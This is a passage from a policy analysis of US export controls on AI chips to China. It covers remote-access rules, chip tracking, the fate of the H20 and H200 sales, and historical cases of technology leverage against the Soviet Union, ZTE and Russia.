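Thompson proposes letting Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and letting Huawei and others manufacture at TSMC again, while closing the loopholes that let Chinese foundries buy Western machines. Huawei would then send less work to SMIC, and Chinese AI companies would have less reason to help build an alternative to CUDA. China would depend on TSMC again, so attacking Taiwan would do China more harm. Because the United States depends on TSMC too, Thompson would also subsidise American chipmaking, including Nvidia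 chips made by Intel.

The plan's drawback is how much China would gain before any crisis. Thompson accepts that it would "unleash China in terms of AI", but given DeepSeek's success, he doubts that the United States could have cut China off anyway.

The "jet-engine strategy" that Pottinger set out in 2023 focuses on the components inside chipmaking machines. Chinese toolmakers buy power supplies, vacuum systems, magnets and other components from the United States, Japan and Europe. Naura, the largest of them, had sales of $1.2 billion in 2021 and relied on suppliers in all three places. Without these components, China would find it harder to build its own machines.

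Pottinger compares the chip trade to the oil trade. His main aim is to prevent China from becoming like OPEC, the exporters' group that can restrict everyone else's supply, rather than to stop it from buying chips. He would still keep chips out of Chinese weapons and supercomputers, and he supports the October 2022 controls. His plan is therefore much less generous than Thompson's, although under both China would buy chips that it could not make.

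They also disagree about whether this dependence already protects Taiwan. Thompson believes that China's need for TSMC has given Beijing a strong reason to leave the island alone. Pottinger doubts that Beijing fears losing Taiwan's chips and thinks chips are unlikely to be the main factor in a decision to invade. He hopes only that a China without its own chip industry would be less confident of getting through a war.

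Both plans assume that China will find machines harder to replace than chips. There is good reason to think so, because ASML assembles its machines from more than 100,000 components, and often only one company makes a given component. Thompson also assumes that Chinese companies would choose better foreign chips even though their government wants them to buy Chinese ones. Pottinger assumes that allied governments would hold back components long enough to matter, at some cost to their own firms.

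Chinese subsidies are a problem for both. Pottinger cites estimates of $160 billion in 2017 and about $150 billion more in 2022, together about six times what Congress set aside for American chipmaking in 2022. With that much public money, SMIC could keep investing even if Huawei took its best orders to TSMC. Withholding components would also send customers that now buy from abroad to Chinese component makers. Thompson admits that a stricter ban on machines makes China more likely to develop its own. If it did so after years of buying the best chips, the United States would have both strengthened China and lost its leverage.

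### Renting computing power

Renting avoids the generator problem, since the chips stay with the data centre and the customer pays for time on them. The supplier can end access within hours, so a threat to do so could matter even in a short crisis. Carrying out the threat also costs the supplier less, because a data centre that drops a Chinese customer can rent the same chips to someone else. For these reasons, Just Security recommends renting out computing, or selling access to American models, if Washington wants lasting leverage.

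Chinese companies already rent a lot of computing power abroad. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether renting out their use counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers. These customers could use chips that were too advanced for them to buy.

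Rented computing still helps a rival build AI. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a company can copy these to its own computers. If the supplier then ends the contract, the company loses the computing it needs to train its next model but keeps the one it has copied. Companies that rent computing only to answer users' requests are more exposed, because their service stops when the supplier cuts off access.

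A seller can try to stop remote users from transferring model weights. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales requires exporters to name intended remote users in China and several other countries and to check that those users observe certain restrictions. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* says the restrictions include limits on transferring model weights. Such limits would make rented access easier to take back, but only if someone could detect that the weights had been copied.

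### The rule of 16 November 2026

The US government has restricted rentals directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will provide a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. It took effect on 19 November.

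The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that share work count as one. A Chinese customer might stay under the limit by using several unconnected sites, but that would be a poor way to train a large model. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

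The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, officials treat the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule makes no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

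The rule could let Washington threaten to cut off rented computing, which it previously had no clear authority to stop. It could grant licences for short periods and refuse to renew them in a crisis. But the Bureau's stated purpose is to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models, which is denial. The Bureau will review applications case by case, and if it refuses most of them, the United States will have given up the kind of access it could most easily have threatened to end. The Indian Express reported that Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". His reaction suggests that a threat to end rentals would have had some force.

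The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over rentals. The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), but it has not become law. The AI Overwatch Act, which leaders cleared for the defence package, also has provisions on remote access.

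The Bureau now says that some earlier rentals were already illegal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. Whatever a court decides, Chinese customers have seen the United States restrict a service they had reason to think was allowed. They will be slower to rely on the next such service, so a threat to withdraw it will be weaker.

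### Chips that report their location or can be disabled

Some proposals would give the seller more control over chips after export. To detect smuggling, the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company declarations and location signals from the chips as options. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the text a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that the inspections need only be periodic, so a smuggler might have time to move chips before or after a visit.

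The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since announced that some cloud companies outside the United States must use its chip-tracking software. Congressional leaders cleared the bill and the Match Act for the defence package in early December.

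Tracking a chip's location mainly makes denial more effective, by exposing smugglers and the companies that supply them. Tracking does not disable the chip, but it could support leverage indirectly, because a threatened cutoff means little to a buyer that can get the same chips from smugglers.

A chip that its seller could disable remotely would be closer to rented computing, because the buyer could lose the chips it already has as well as future deliveries. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and finds that enforcement built into the hardware is among the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to put into wide use. A threat to switch off a rival's chips is therefore unlikely to help in a crisis over the next few years.

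Such controls would also make buyers more wary. Beijing has already warned publicly about security risks in American chips, and an advertised off switch would confirm its suspicions. Even a chip that only reported its location might seem like a step toward one.

In the earlier example, if the seller could disable its chips, a buyer of three million could lose them all at once. But if fear of this led the buyer to purchase only a tenth as many, it would have only 300,000 to lose, while ending sales of ordinary chips would have withheld a million in the first year. The seller would have less leverage than if it had sold ordinary chips, though the buyer would also have gained much less computing power from the trade.

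## Whether selling second-tier chips kept China dependent

Chinese officials were wary of American chips whether or not the chips had an off switch. From July 2025 the United States again permitted sales of second-tier Nvidia chips to China, first the H20 and then the H200. American officials hoped that Chinese developers would come to depend on them. Few of these chips reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing kept them out.

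### From the H20 ban to Nvidia's halt

The H20 sold well until April 2025, when US officials told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export the chip to China. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Hopper GPUs are now dead to the Chinese market* reports that the company sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, had to hold back another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next quarter.

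On 14 July Nvidia announced that the Trump administration had promised it licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the decision on television the next day (Rabello, *Lutnick*, 2025). He wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software built for them. He said the United States was selling only its "fourth best" chip. According to Rhodium Group, he also suggested that the decision was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales, but Fortune (2025) reported in late August that Washington had published no regulation requiring the payment.

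Beijing discouraged the purchases almost at once. In July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the H20. In August the authorities told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, which left about 700,000 H20s idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Nvidia had estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if the political obstacles cleared. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call puts sales at about $50 million.

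In November Beijing required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese chips. Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) reports that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel any planned purchases.

President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December 2025 in return for 25% of the proceeds. Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. But Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to justify their demand, and considered making importers buy Chinese chips as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. By May 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, which The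 Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth* attributes to Beijing's refusal to approve them.

Beijing relented slightly in the summer and began to admit small batches of H200s. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, approved each purchase. Officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference.

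On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H20 and H200. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. The company was under scrutiny over its business in China, and its longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts licensed Hopper sales to China at about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, so stopping them cost the company little. Washington had not ordered the halt or publicly attached any demand to it, so the US gained no concession from China in return.

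### Approved, sold, stored and admitted

News reports give very different figures for this trade because they count chips at different stages.

| Stage | Quantity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Licences sought | 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Licences approved | About 879,000 of those chips | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Sold by Nvidia | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
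| Stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | November 2026 |
| Admitted to the mainland | About 10,000 H200s for each of several large companies | By November 2026 |

The licensing figures come from records that a congressional committee released in November, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The records show which sales the Commerce Department allowed, but an approved order might never ship. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) notes that the records still listed the orders as "not shipped".

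Nvidia has not said how many chips its $2.4 billion in sales represents. ServerNews puts the price of an H200 at about $27,000, which would mean roughly 90,000 chips. The real number could be higher, because the total may include cheaper Hopper chips such as the H20.

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were stored in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter, so Nvidia or its distributors probably still owned most of them. In August, Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* had mentioned a reported Nvidia inventory of 500,000 chips, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

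Who owns the chips in Hong Kong matters because the city is part of China but outside the mainland's customs border. If Chinese companies own them, Beijing can let them into the mainland whenever it likes, and Nvidia's halt will have little effect until those chips run out. If Nvidia owns them, it may be able to sell them elsewhere.

Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that "very few" H200s had been shipped. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. His statement is consistent with the later figures if most of the chips moved after he spoke. The quarter in which Nvidia made its $2.4 billion of sales began about two weeks later, and the report of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong came in the autumn. His statement also shows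 that approvals are a poor guide to deliveries, because the Commerce Department had approved all 879,000 chips by the end of May.

Beijing gave up a lot of computing power by leaving these chips in Hong Kong. By the measure used in US export rules, 600,000 H200s have about two-thirds of the processing power of all the AI chips that the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Since Beijing turned away so many chips, it is unlikely to fear a threat to stop selling them.

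### The case for selling

Supporters of sales argue that a ban gives Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei or another domestic firm. Their orders pay for new factories and better designs, and their engineers write software for Huawei's chips and report faults in them. Selling Nvidia chips to China would deprive Huawei of some of that money and experience. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, added that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition would strengthen them abroad.

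Chinese chipmakers' finances fit the argument. In August 2025, Cambricon, a smaller rival of Huawei, reported a roughly 44-fold rise in revenue (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia's China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump*). Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) says the forecast rested on orders already received, including from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which also wanted the H200.

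In a leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, similarly tells investors in May 2026 that open access to Nvidia's chips would make domestic substitution much harder commercially. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that, in the same transcript, he suggests that paying 50%, 100% or even 200% more for a Huawei system could be acceptable when Nvidia's is unavailable. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. If it is, Huawei has been able to charge prices that it could not sustain if it had to compete with Nvidia.

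The argument about foreign markets is weaker for now. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in autumn 2026 that the company had no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because it could not meet demand at home, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. While that shortage lasts, keeping Nvidia out of China also keeps Huawei's chips in China. Exports would become a more serious concern once Huawei could make more chips than Chinese customers wanted.

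### Why sales may not create dependence

In July 2025, Rhodium Group accepted that Nvidia's software would draw Chinese developers to the H20, but expected them to support Huawei at the same time. After three years of tightening controls and the recent H20 ban, the developers knew that Washington might cut them off again. They would use American chips to meet immediate needs while Huawei improved, so the sales would help China reach self-sufficiency.

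Rhodium Group also noted that a sliding scale creates a perverse incentive. If Washington permits better chips whenever Huawei catches up, Beijing has another reason to help Huawei, because each advance also gives China access to better American chips. A fixed limit does not create this incentive, but it leaves Huawei with less competition.

Lutnick's argument assumed that Nvidia's Chinese customers would decide what to buy, but after August 2025 their government largely decided for them. Rhodium Group pointed to energy-efficiency rules from 2024 that technically ruled out installing the H20, though officials might not enforce them, and to security reviews that could exclude foreign equipment. The state data-centre guidance of November 2025 was much more direct.

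A ban does not immediately increase Huawei's sales, because Huawei already cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Liang reportedly asked for 200,000 Huawei chips to train a model and received 16,000. H200s admitted in 2026 would mostly have added to China's computing power, with little effect on how many chips Huawei made that year.

Competition from Nvidia could still reduce Huawei's output in later years by lowering Huawei's prices. The price of its 950PR chip reportedly rose by about 20% in 2026 as DeepSeek's latest model increased demand, and higher prices leave more money for factories. Huawei's foundry, SMIC, is trying to increase its most advanced production fivefold within two years. If SMIC succeeds, Huawei may need customers more than manufacturing capacity, so competition from Nvidia would hurt it more. The argument for selling therefore grows stronger as Huawei's output rises,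 but by then Chinese companies also need Nvidia less.

### How much of the market Nvidia lost

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market vary widely. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said it had fallen from 95% to zero. The investment research firm Bernstein put it at 66% in 2024 and 40% in 2025, and projected 8% for 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share by number of chips was just under 60% in 2025, when Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million chips.

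These figures differ partly because they cover different periods. Huang's figure of zero applies to the period after the bans took effect, while the annual figures for 2025 include H20s sold before April. Official sales figures also leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so Nvidia's share of the computing that Chinese developers use is larger than its share of recorded sales.

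Chinese chips can gain market share in China without any increase in their production. In December 2025 the market research firm TrendForce (2025) forecast that Chinese chips would take about 50% of the country's high-end market in 2026, and that imports such as the H200 would take nearly 30%. By August it doubted that many H200s would get in, and TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put the domestic share at nearly 90%. If the imports in the December forecast were removed and not replaced, the same number of Chinese chips would make up 50/70, or 71%, of the smaller market. Missing imports alone could therefore account for about half of the rise from 50% to 90%.

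Output is a better measure of substitution, and it has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. DIGITIMES expects shipments of high-end chips from all Chinese vendors to rise by 136% in 2026, to 2.12 million, while TrendForce expects growth of 83%. Either rate would be fast, though from a small base.

American officials underestimated this growth when they allowed H20 sales to China again. Rhodium Group reported at the time that internal US government sources put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 chips, while outside estimates reached 700,000 or more. Epoch AI's later figure is close to the outside estimates. Much of the difference came from chips that TSMC had made for two Huawei front companies.

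### What would have happened without the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the export controls of October 2022. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for much greater self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, about 204 billion in 2019, and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. The faster growth is consistent with the controls having pushed Beijing to spend more, but three rounds are too few to show that they did.

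Huawei was also designing AI chips before the 2022 controls. It released the Ascend 310 in 2018 and the Ascend 910 in 2019 (TMTPost, *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*, 2025), and would probably have kept designing them whatever Washington did in 2022. The number it would have sold without the controls is harder to estimate. Washington had already restricted Huawei in 2019, so the three years before the chip controls do not show how the company would have fared without American pressure.

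Manufacturing gives clearer evidence that restrictions caused substitution. Huawei used TSMC until the United States stopped it, and later obtained TSMC's chips through front companies, which it would hardly have done if it had preferred to manufacture in China. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Xu said on stage that export controls forced Huawei to build a domestic supply chain. Huawei has an interest in appearing to have overcome foreign pressure, but its dealings with TSMC support his claim.

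Chinese companies' orders also suggest that they still wanted Nvidia's chips and were not switching to Huawei by choice. They bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s when both governments let them. Sellers sought licences to send them 3.4 million advanced chips in six months, and by late October 2026 an unofficial seller was asking about three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s. Last autumn ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a less powerful Nvidia product that American rules allow. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 60 Chinese executives which found that domestic substitution was making progress but Nvidia's products were still popular.

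Beijing's limits on chip purchases in 2025 and 2026 are the hardest to explain. Washington had reopened the market, so American bans no longer explained why Chinese data centres lacked the H20 or H200. Beijing may always have meant to exclude foreign chips once domestic ones were good enough. Or the controls may have convinced it that it could not rely on American supply, and it still believed this after the bans ended. Rhodium Group leans towards the second explanation. It thought that a strategy of keeping China dependent had merit and was arguably viable before October 2022, but was no longer viable by 2025.

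Beijing's treatment of comparable goods that Washington has never restricted could help separate these explanations. The controls probably made little difference to Chinese policy if officials exclude those goods as firmly as Nvidia's chips, and probably mattered a great deal if officials still readily allow them. Buyers' behavior could also help. If Beijing lifted its limits while Washington kept permitting sales, orders for Huawei's chips would show how much of the switch to them would last once buyers could choose freely.

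On present evidence, China would have designed its own AI chips even without American controls, but its companies would have bought fewer of them and had TSMC make more of them. The controls sped up the shift to domestic chips, and Beijing's import limits have since kept it going. Washington's decision to permit sales again in 2025 could not undo the shift because it could not restore confidence that the supply would last.

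### What China still depends on

Chinese companies have made the most progress in inference, which means running finished models. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips and software before releasing it in April 2026, and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services offered the model within hours of its release. V4 can also run on Nvidia's chips, so developers who use it are not tied to either company. This weakens the idea that Nvidia's CUDA software would keep Chinese users on its chips, at least for inference.

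Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia's. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Chinese developers thus kept relying on American chips even when they could not buy them legally, because China could not make enough chips of equal quality. Permitted sales contributed little to this dependence.

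Huawei's chips also contain foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processors made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. China can make very little of this memory, which is stacked in layers beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026, or 510,000, will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. It expects Huawei to use up its stockpile during the year. If Huawei then has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output of computing power could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until the end of 2028.

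## What happened when technology was withheld to change a rival's conduct

A supplier can withhold technology that a rival depends on, but the rival may prefer to go without it rather than change its conduct. The United States withheld, or threatened to withhold, technology from the Soviet Union in the 1970s, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Russia in 2021–22 and China in 2025. It got clear results only from ZTE and China, where it asked for the least.

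| Target | What Washington wanted | Dependence on American technology | What the target did | How the target later protected itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1970s | Restraint abroad, freer emigration, milder treatment of dissidents | High for computers and some oil equipment, low otherwise | Gave way on some points, for disputed reasons | Found other suppliers and won a guarantee on grain |
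| ZTE, 2018 | Obedience to US sanctions law | Nearly total | Paid a fine and replaced its board | Stayed exposed, while Huawei and Beijing prepared for similar bans |
| Russia, 2021–22 | No invasion of Ukraine | High for advanced chips | Invaded | Bought chips through other countries |
| China, 2025 | Faster deliveries of rare earths | High for chip-design software | Eased deliveries | Expanded its own export controls |

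### Trade with the Soviet Union

The political scientist Michael Mastanduno distinguishes three policies. Economic warfare aims to weaken an adversary's whole economy, a strategic embargo covers only goods of direct military value, and linkage makes trade depend on the adversary's conduct. His example is a simple integrated circuit that Soviet factories could make enough of for the army but not for civilian industry. A government waging economic warfare would refuse to sell it. A strategic embargo would allow the sale of the circuit but not of know-how that could lead to better ones. Under linkage, the decision would depend on recent Soviet conduct.

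In 1969 American law moved from economic warfare towards a strategic embargo. Congress dropped the aim of restraining the "economic potential" of communist countries and concentrated on goods that would greatly strengthen their armed forces, according to *Economic Leverage on the Soviet Union in the 1980s* (Becker, 1984). Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, then added linkage, seeking Soviet restraint in the Middle East, Berlin and Southeast Asia in return for trade.

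*East-West Economic Relations and Soviet Behavior* (Phillips, 1988) quotes Kissinger's memoirs on how Washington used trade restrictions to influence Soviet conduct. Washington eased restrictions slightly in 1971, after progress on arms control and Berlin, and eased them further after the Moscow summit of 1972. It approved credits one project at a time. Kissinger preferred projects that took a long time to complete, because the Soviet Union would need American cooperation until they were finished.

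In December 1974, Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which tied normal tariffs and government credits to freedom of emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. In response, Moscow rejected the trade agreement it had negotiated with Washington. A 1978 Time article, *Is trade a good weapon?*, blamed the amendment for an immediate fall in exit visas.

The emigration figures are less clear. According to *Technology and East-West Trade* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), Jewish emigration rose from about 14,000 in 1971 to almost 35,000 in 1973, while Congress was considering the amendment. It fell to 20,700 in 1974 and 13,300 in 1975, but the law passed only at the end of 1974, so it cannot explain that year's fall. Emigration recovered to nearly 30,000 in 1978 with the law still in force. Some specialists thought Moscow was adjusting emigration to suit its foreign policy. Others thought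 fewer people applied after the 1973 war made Israel look dangerous. Nobody could settle the question because the Soviet government kept the number of applications secret.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had recently coordinated security planning at the White House, made the best-known case for conditional access in *Trade, Technology, and Leverage* (Huntington, Holzman and colleagues, 1978). He wanted the president to be able to open or close the "technological door" as Soviet conduct changed, and rejected both economic warfare and unconditional trade. He thought rewards would work better than penalties. His plan required central control over trade policy, because a president could hardly match offers to Soviet behaviour without it.

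Critics said that the Soviet Union imported too little for export controls to matter. Huntington replied that imports were crucial to important parts of the Soviet economy and that the country's growing economic problems would make it more willing to bargain. Some also argued that it could buy from Europe or Japan instead, but he replied that the United States had a virtual monopoly in several critical areas.

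The Office of Technology Assessment's figures only partly support him. The United States supplied 9.1% of the high-technology goods that the Soviet Union bought from the West in 1977, while West Germany, Japan and France together supplied more than 62%. The office found an American near-monopoly only in computers and some oil and gas equipment. The other large suppliers generally opposed using trade for political pressure. The office also expected that the Soviet Union could make anything it wanted badly enough, at a cost to the rest of its economy.

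In July 1978, after Soviet courts convicted the dissidents Anatoly Shcharansky and Alexander Ginzburg, President Jimmy Carter tried to put pressure on Moscow by restricting technology exports. He cancelled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Univac computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency, which wanted it for the 1980 Moscow Olympics. He also required licences for exports of oil technology. Time reported that the administration was split. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, expected the pressure to win concessions. Commerce Secretary Juanita Kreps thought it would only cost American companies sales, and another official doubted that Moscow would free dissidents over a computer it could buy from France.

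Moscow released Ginzburg in a prisoner exchange in 1979 but kept Shcharansky in prison until 1986. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, told Congress that the American response might have contributed to lighter sentences in later trials, according to Phillips. He admitted that this was hard to judge.

The cancellation was also an unclear signal. *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics*, a newspaper article from a week earlier, reported fears that the Soviet army could adapt the system for its own communications. Washington had already refused a Soviet request for a more powerful computer, the Cyber 76. Time explained that American defence agencies used an earlier model to interpret satellite data and break codes. If Carter would have blocked the Tass computer for similar reasons, Moscow did not lose the sale because of the trials, and a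 milder verdict would not have saved it.

Carter was meanwhile expected to allow a much larger sale, in which Dresser Industries would supply a $144 million plant for making drill bits, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Carter Takes Economic Action Against the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union therefore risked losing only a small purchase over a matter its leaders considered important. Becker thinks leverage is most likely to work when a government attaches a large reward or penalty to a fairly minor political demand, and finds that most earlier attempts did the opposite.

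The United States repeated the mistake in 1980, when it cut grain sales to the Soviet Union to punish it for invading Afghanistan. The Soviet Union bought grain from Argentina, Australia, Canada and the European Community instead. A 1983 agreement then guaranteed it 9 to 12 million tons of American grain a year for five years, and the United States gave up the right to use those sales for foreign policy. The Soviet Union had become less exposed to a cutoff without growing more grain, because American farmers also wanted the sales.

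### ZTE

In 2017 ZTE, which makes telephone networks and smartphones, admitted breaking US sanctions on Iran and North Korea and promised to discipline the employees responsible. The Commerce Department found that ZTE had paid some of them bonuses and lied about it, so in April 2018 the department barred American firms for seven years from supplying the company. ZTE depended on American chips and on Google's version of the Android operating system. Within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped.

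In June 2018, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept for ten years a compliance team chosen by Washington. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July. ZTE had good reason to believe the threat, since the ban was already in force, and to believe that complying would end it.

In the earlier inequality, L was close to the value of the whole company, while G was only what ZTE gained from ignoring the sanctions and protecting a few employees. States seldom face such a lopsided choice, because they can tax their citizens to pay for substitutes, ration what they have, and retaliate. A company's owners can also replace its managers to save the business, as ZTE's did. A government told to replace itself would probably let the country bear heavy losses before agreeing, because its leaders would be giving up their own positions.

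ZTE had some help from its government. In May, while the ban was in force, President Trump said he was working with President Xi Jinping to get the company back into business, and he tied this to a larger trade deal. The Senate voted to restore the ban, partly because it objected to trading away a penalty for breaking the law, but Congress dropped the provision from the final bill.

ZTE went on using American chips after the settlement, but Beijing and Huawei reacted more strongly. Days after the ban, Xi called for faster progress in core technologies. The ban on ZTE also gave other companies time to prepare, and Huawei stockpiled American components before Washington restricted it in 2019. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for China policy, Huawei later became arguably stronger by developing its own technology, including an operating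 system.

### Russia

From December 2021 the Biden administration warned that an invasion of Ukraine would bring much heavier penalties than Russia's seizure of Crimea had in 2014. In January it said these would include new export controls, which could block chips made abroad with American technology, as the United States had done to Huawei. Russia would struggle to replace those chips because its designers relied on TSMC for their best processors and its own plants were many years behind. Russia invaded anyway on 24 February 2022, and the United States announced the controls the same day.

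Ukraine's president had asked for sanctions to be imposed before any invasion. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, replied that imposing them early would remove their deterrent effect, the same point Schelling made about penalties already imposed.

Moscow had some reason to doubt the warning. The response in 2014 had been mild, and in January Biden suggested that the allies might disagree over how to answer a "minor incursion". On 21 February President Vladimir Putin said that the West would find a pretext for new sanctions whatever Russia did. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he believed that sanctions would come either way, even severe ones would have done little to deter him from invading.

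Russia had built up financial reserves and encouraged domestic production since 2014. After the invasion, it legalised imports without the brand owners' permission, and its companies bought Western chips through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and elsewhere. The controls made chips more expensive and harder to get, but they did not make Russia withdraw.

The failure shows that dependence on foreign chips does not by itself prevent a war, even when the other side has announced its response in advance. It does not show whether Putin doubted the warning, expected a quick victory that would make sanctions short-lived, or wanted Ukraine enough to accept the full consequences. A clearer threat might work in the first two cases, but not in the third. The case also does not isolate the effect of the chip threat, because the same warning included financial sanctions.

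One case should also change an estimate only moderately. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such threats stop half of all planned attacks or only a tenth of them. Seeing one threat fail should lower the probability of the more hopeful view from 50% to 36%. Several failures should lower it much further, but only if successes are as easy to see.

In March 2022 Biden said that "sanctions never deter", although a few weeks earlier his officials had said the threat of sanctions was meant to deter.

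### Chip-design software for rare earths

China began the 2025 exchange of controls on 4 April, two days after Trump announced new tariffs, by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Rare earths are metals used in small, powerful magnets for cars, electronics and missiles, and China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets. In Geneva in May, the two governments agreed to reduce tariffs, but China still issued export licences slowly, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week.

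In late May the United States withheld, in return, the software that engineers use to design chips. The Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and a US-based division of Siemens, which supply most of the design software used in China, that they needed licences to sell there. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up rare-earth exports, and in early July the United States lifted the software restrictions.

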